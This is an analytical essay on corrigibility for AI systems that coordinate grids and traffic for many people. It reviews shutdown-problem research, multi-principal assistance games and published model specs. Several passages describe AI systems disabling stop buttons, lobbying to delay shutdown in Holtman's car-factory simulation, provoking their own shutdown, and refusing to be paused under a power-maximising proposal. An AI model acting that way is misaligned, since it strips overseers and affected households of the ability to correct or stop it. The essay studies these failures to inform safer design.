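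An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets those entitled to correct it or shut it down do so. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a stop button if they break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds other systems.

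It is hard to make an AI accept being shut down, because an AI that pursues almost any goal does better by staying on. Suppose a coordinator scores 100 points for a normal day's work and 60 for shutting down when its programmers press the stop button, which they have a 10% chance of doing. Its expected score is 96. If the effort of disabling the button takes two points off its score, it can get 98 for certain, so it disables the button. If its designers raise the reward for shutting down to 150, it does better by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. If they set the reward at 100, it gains nothing by preventing a shutdown or causing one.

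Soares and colleagues proved that both failures can occur and explored this kind of indifference, but none of their proposals met all their requirements. For example, an indifferent system may have no reason to keep its own stop button working. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) instead lets the AI refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into disabling buttons. Hudson scores each action as if the AI had refused and adds a small bonus for accepting. The AI therefore acts as it would have anyway and accepts the correction.

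These methods assume one overseer, or one group whose members all want the same thing. Soares and colleagues write about "the programmers", and Hudson about a single developer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a system with one shutdown button, and *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) illustrates its proposal with an AI that buys groceries and paints a car for one person.

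Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that an AI will do a person no harm on average if three conditions hold: it obeys requests to shut down, it ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping, and stopping it does no harm on average. They stress that an AI has this property only in relation to a particular person. A householder and a grid operator could both monitor the same coordinator carefully and, because their interests differ, give it opposite instructions.

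The third condition closes a loophole that matters for infrastructure, in which a coordinator obeys every order to stop but becomes so indispensable that no sensible person would give one. A utility that dismissed its control room staff would soon depend on its coordinator that much.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, asks who should be allowed to press an AI's stop button, and when. An AI's owners may profit from behaviour that everyone else wants to stop, and emergency services may need to stop a fast, powerful AI without consulting the owners. Holtman notes that such conflicts of interest are not new, and leaves the policy to others.

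Holtman also simulated an AI that runs a car factory. The AI earned two points for each petrol car and one for each electric car until the public pressed a button, after which it lost two points for each petrol car. People would have pressed the button after the sixth round, but the AI diverted some of its production into lobbying to delay them. With enough influence, it prevented them from pressing the button at all. It stopped lobbying after Holtman corrected its scoring. A coordinator that earned points for every megawatt saved would have a similar incentive to persuade regulators that householders don't need an unlock button.

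### Three powers to stop a coordinator

A right to stop the coordinator could mean any of three powers.

| Power | Household | Driver | Router owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt oneself | Stay out of the programme | Ignore assigned routes | Keep the router out of the provider's scans |
| Stop an action against oneself | Unlock the thermostat | Have a barrier raised | Restore the connection |
| Halt the whole system | End the event in every home | End route assignment across the city | Switch off attack detection for every customer |

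If a household exempts itself or unlocks its own thermostat, the utility loses about a kilowatt. A utility that can manage without 12,500 of its 62,500 homes could let that many do either. Unlocking also helps people who fall ill after they join. The router owner's case is different because restoring the connection would also restart the attack.

Halting the whole system is far more disruptive. Suppose any of 100,000 users can do it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on a given day. The average user would press the button about once in 2,700 years. But the chance that at least one of them presses it today is

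1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%,

so the system would stop on about 35 days a year. To limit this to one day a year, the average user would have to press the button only once in 100,000 years.

Requiring two people to press on the same day would reduce stoppages to about 0.5% of days, and requiring three would reduce them to about one day in 18 years. These figures assume that people act independently, but thousands may be angry about the same lockout on a hot evening, and three friends can agree to press together.

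Stopping a coordinator can also do harm. If 50,000 thermostats return to their usual settings at once, 50 MW of demand comes back when the grid is least able to supply it. Soares and colleagues noted that even defining a safe shutdown is difficult. A grid coordinator would have to hand over control to fixed rules or human operators before it stopped.

Holtman describes a stop button that lets the AI run only while it keeps receiving signed messages of permission. If a coordinating AI needed such messages from both the utility and the regulator, either could stop it by withholding its messages, but no single householder could stop it.

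### The case for yielding to individuals

A refusal can alert the coordinator to a mistake. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. Suppose raising a thermostat gains 10 points in the 90% of homes where everyone is healthy and loses 50 in the 10% where someone is ill. A coordinator that ignores refusals gains an average of 4 points per home. If it respects them, and only the homes with an ill person refuse, it gains an average of 9.

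Carey and Everitt point out that an AI of this kind may ignore people who are less rational. In this example, if more than about 56% of the healthy households refused as well, the coordinator would score better by ignoring every refusal. Yet these households could be rational free riders, who refuse because most of the benefit goes to other people. In the game, the AI and the person want the same outcome, but a free rider and the city do not, so the AI can learn from a refusal what the household would lose but not what the city would gain.

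*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may do better by disabling its off-switch if it can see things that the person can't, even when both want the same outcome. On a power grid, for example, the coordinator can see the reserves but not that a household's baby is ill. If either side can tell the other everything it knows, the other can make the decision alone. The household can explain its situation in one sentence, while the coordinator can hardly explain the state of the whole grid, so this seems to favour letting the coordinator decide once it has listened to the household.

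But a family that told the coordinator everything relevant would have to reveal things such as its illnesses, its finances and who sleeps in which room. An unlock button lets the family keep all that private.

Yielding to individuals also limits the damage if something is wrong with the AI. Its goals may be subtly mistaken, or an intruder may take it over. If the system can lock owners out of 62,500 thermostats, so can whoever controls it. The AI may also lack information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

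Supporters of a public overseer can reply that individual refusals provide little protection. If ten households unlock their thermostats, the other 62,490 are no safer, and most people have no way to tell that a forecast is wrong. A regulator who sees the data from every home and can halt the system protects everyone at once. But if the regulator is careless, every household loses that protection, which is a good reason to have both a regulator and a right to refuse.

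Making the AI obey its developer isn't enough to prevent harm. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. By that definition, a coordinator that endangers an ill tenant exactly as its developer intended is not misaligned. They class most harms from conflicts among many people and AI systems as structural risks, which their work doesn't cover.

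Finally, Pettit's objection to arbitrary power supports giving each household a way to unlock its own thermostat. It counts against giving everyone a button that halts the whole system, because any one person could then shut it down at will for all 100,000 people.

### The case for yielding to a public overseer

The best argument for a public overseer is that a single veto can block what everyone else wants. That is a good reason to let only a body with a legitimate mandate, such as a regulator, halt the whole programme. But it does little to justify stopping households from unlocking their own thermostats, because the programme keeps running for everyone else when one household refuses.

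Another argument is that a system can affect people without having to obey them. A burglar alarm affects burglars, but that doesn't entitle them to switch it off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A submissive coordinator would reconnect an attacking router if anyone asked it to.

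Householders can object that, unlike burglars, they pay for the grid and may own the thermostat. Whoever builds the system chooses its principals, so a utility can't settle the dispute by pointing out that it didn't include its customers among them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats whose interests come first as partly a governance question, which engineers can't settle alone.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the two positions easier to combine. It replaces the single button with requests to shut down, which the AI must obey in specified circumstances. A designer could then require a coordinator to obey the regulator's request to halt at any time, a household's request to unlock its own thermostat in nearly all circumstances, and a router owner's request to reconnect only once the attack has stopped.

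### Serving many people at once

A coordinator could instead treat everyone it affects as a principal, but current language models are not well suited to this. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), developers typically design models to satisfy one user's request, and the models have no built-in way to distinguish users' roles or resolve conflicts between users.

One approach extends *assistance games*, in which an AI acts for a person whose preferences it has to infer. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that acts for many people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. This gives people a reason to mislead it. If a coordinator divides 3 kW between two households according to how badly each says it needs power, both will report an emergency. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any fixed procedure for choosing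 among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards people for acting against their true preferences.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) avoid this problem by having people act for themselves first, while the AI watches, before it acts for everyone. If people earn enough of their total reward through their own actions, they lose more by pretending than they gain. For example, a household that wanted to seem sensitive to heat would have to overcool its home for weeks. If that added $40 to its bill and brought only $15 worth of better treatment, the household would have no reason to pretend.

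Poverty can look like indifference under this method, because a tenant who can't afford air conditioning appears not to mind the heat. Maximising the sum of payoffs also gives nobody a veto, so saving a million drivers a few minutes each could still outweigh getting one passenger to dialysis.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should increase people's power without guessing what they want. By power they mean, roughly, how many different goals a person could achieve. If *V* is the person's chance of achieving a particular goal, they calculate

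*X* = the sum of *V*² over all the goals the person might have,

and measure power as log₂ *X*. Someone who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has an *X* of 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has an *X* of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or no power. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours reliable choices.

The AI tries to minimise the sum of 1/*X* to combine people's power at a given moment. Taking away someone's last choice lowers their *X* from 2 to 1, which adds 0.5 to the sum. No benefit to one other person who already has a choice can make up for this, because that person's 1/*X* starts at 0.5 or less and never reaches zero. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly for this reason.

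However, the formula protects a person only against one other person, because the gains of several people can add up to more than that person's loss. If two neighbours each go from two options to five, the sum falls by 0.6, which outweighs the 0.5. If opening a road raises each driver's *X* from 10 to 10.01, about 5,000 drivers outweigh one passenger's last choice. A lockout would also usually score better than an outage. Reducing a household from 10 options to 8 adds 0.025 to the sum, while reducing it from 10 to 2 adds 0.4, or 16 times as much.

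One feature of the proposal would help holdouts. The AI assumes that people expect it to do the worst thing it has not ruled out, so it can increase their power by making binding promises. A coordinator built this way would have a reason to promise, for example, never to let a room get hotter than 82°F.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might shift power from some people to others, and might sometimes refuse to let anyone destroy or even pause it. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the AI would do these things only when they increased power overall. On a grid, this behavior would be a serious flaw, because the people who lost power would have the most reason to pause the AI.

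In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way in all five training runs. Only one person was present, so the robot never had to choose between people.

### What AI developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, including whose instructions come first. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users, much as an employer instructs staff, but can't turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

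OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its guidelines for AI behaviour, on 29 October 2026. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The five values include care for the people affected and support for people's ability to make their own choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision also adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reported.

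Suppose a utility uses one of these models at its help desk and tells it not to unlock thermostats during an emergency. A mother writes that the bedroom has reached 86°F and her baby is limp. Both companies' rules normally put the utility's instruction ahead of the mother's request. Under Anthropic's rules, the assistant would still have to say that it can't unlock the thermostat, and tell her to move the baby somewhere cooler and call for medical help. It could not pretend that the lock was a technical fault. OpenAI's value of care supports the same response.

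The decision is harder if the assistant is technically able to unlock the thermostat. Anthropic's constitution makes an exception to operators' instructions when following them would keep users from help they urgently need, and the model would have to judge whether cooler air counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec much like the old one in practice and complains that many of its new examples don't help with difficult cases because their answers are obvious. The utility shouldn't leave this decision to the model, so the assistant should pass the case straight to the staff who take calls about lockouts.

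The priorities can reverse if somebody else deploys the same model. In an app that the family uses to run its own home, the family is the user and the utility is an outsider. Claude should treat an outsider's instructions as information rather than orders, while still being considerate towards them. The same model could therefore defend the lockout at the help desk and argue against it in the family's app.

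*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a test of this kind of loyalty, with 75 conversations in which an AI represents one party while another may press it for information or concessions. If a utility treats its customers as the other party, a model that scores well might be worse for a family that needs a concession.

Neither company's rules provide a public overseer for the grid. Askell and colleagues use "safety" mainly to mean Anthropic's own ability to oversee and correct Claude. Anthropic has to comply with regulation, but it has no public mandate to run a power system. A regulator that may need to halt a coordinator should therefore be able to do so without going through the company that trained the model.

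### Refusing illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* proposes that an AI agent should refuse to break the law, no matter who it works for. The paper calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it. A law-following coordinator would refuse a German network operator's order to cut a heat pump below the guaranteed 4.2 kW.

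The proposal in *Law-Following AI* is strongest for AI that exercises government power, partly because immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. ERCOT, for example, has sovereign immunity in Texas. If customers can't easily sue after an unlawful override, it matters more that the software won't carry one out. The paper is less certain about private uses and about which laws an AI must follow, and it allows that an AI might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. It also assumes a single principal for simplicity, so it doesn't address which instruction an AI should follow when two lawful ones conflict.

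A person who refuses to cooperate and an operator who overrides them are often both within the law, as when a household refuses a request and a utility with a broadly worded contract locks the household's thermostat. An AI's duty to obey the law also doesn't give it authority to enforce the law against other people. For example, staying within its own powers doesn't give a coordinator the right to punish a driver for speeding.

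### How language models weigh one person against many

If a coordinator relies on a language model's judgment, its decisions may depend on whether the utility has the model decide alone or in a group. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas to consider alone and then in groups of two or three. In groups, they were more likely to accept directly sacrificing someone to benefit others. All the models shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. When the harm was less personal, being in a group did not significantly change their answers.

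A utility might have several models review each lockout, hoping that they would be more cautious together. This experiment suggests that they could instead approve an override that each would have rejected alone. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and judging a written dilemma differs from controlling a grid, so a utility should test the models it plans to use.

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models chose the next step in medical cases and tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. Who was making the decision influenced them more than any other part of the context. They were much less likely to choose a step that respected the patient's autonomy when a committee was deciding than when an individual or a medical team was.

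A coordinator could be sensitive to wording in the same way. A model told that it assists a grid reliability committee might give a household's refusal less weight than the same model told that it helps a customer, even when the facts are identical. A utility can check this before summer by giving the model the same 1,000 refusals under both descriptions and counting how many decisions change.
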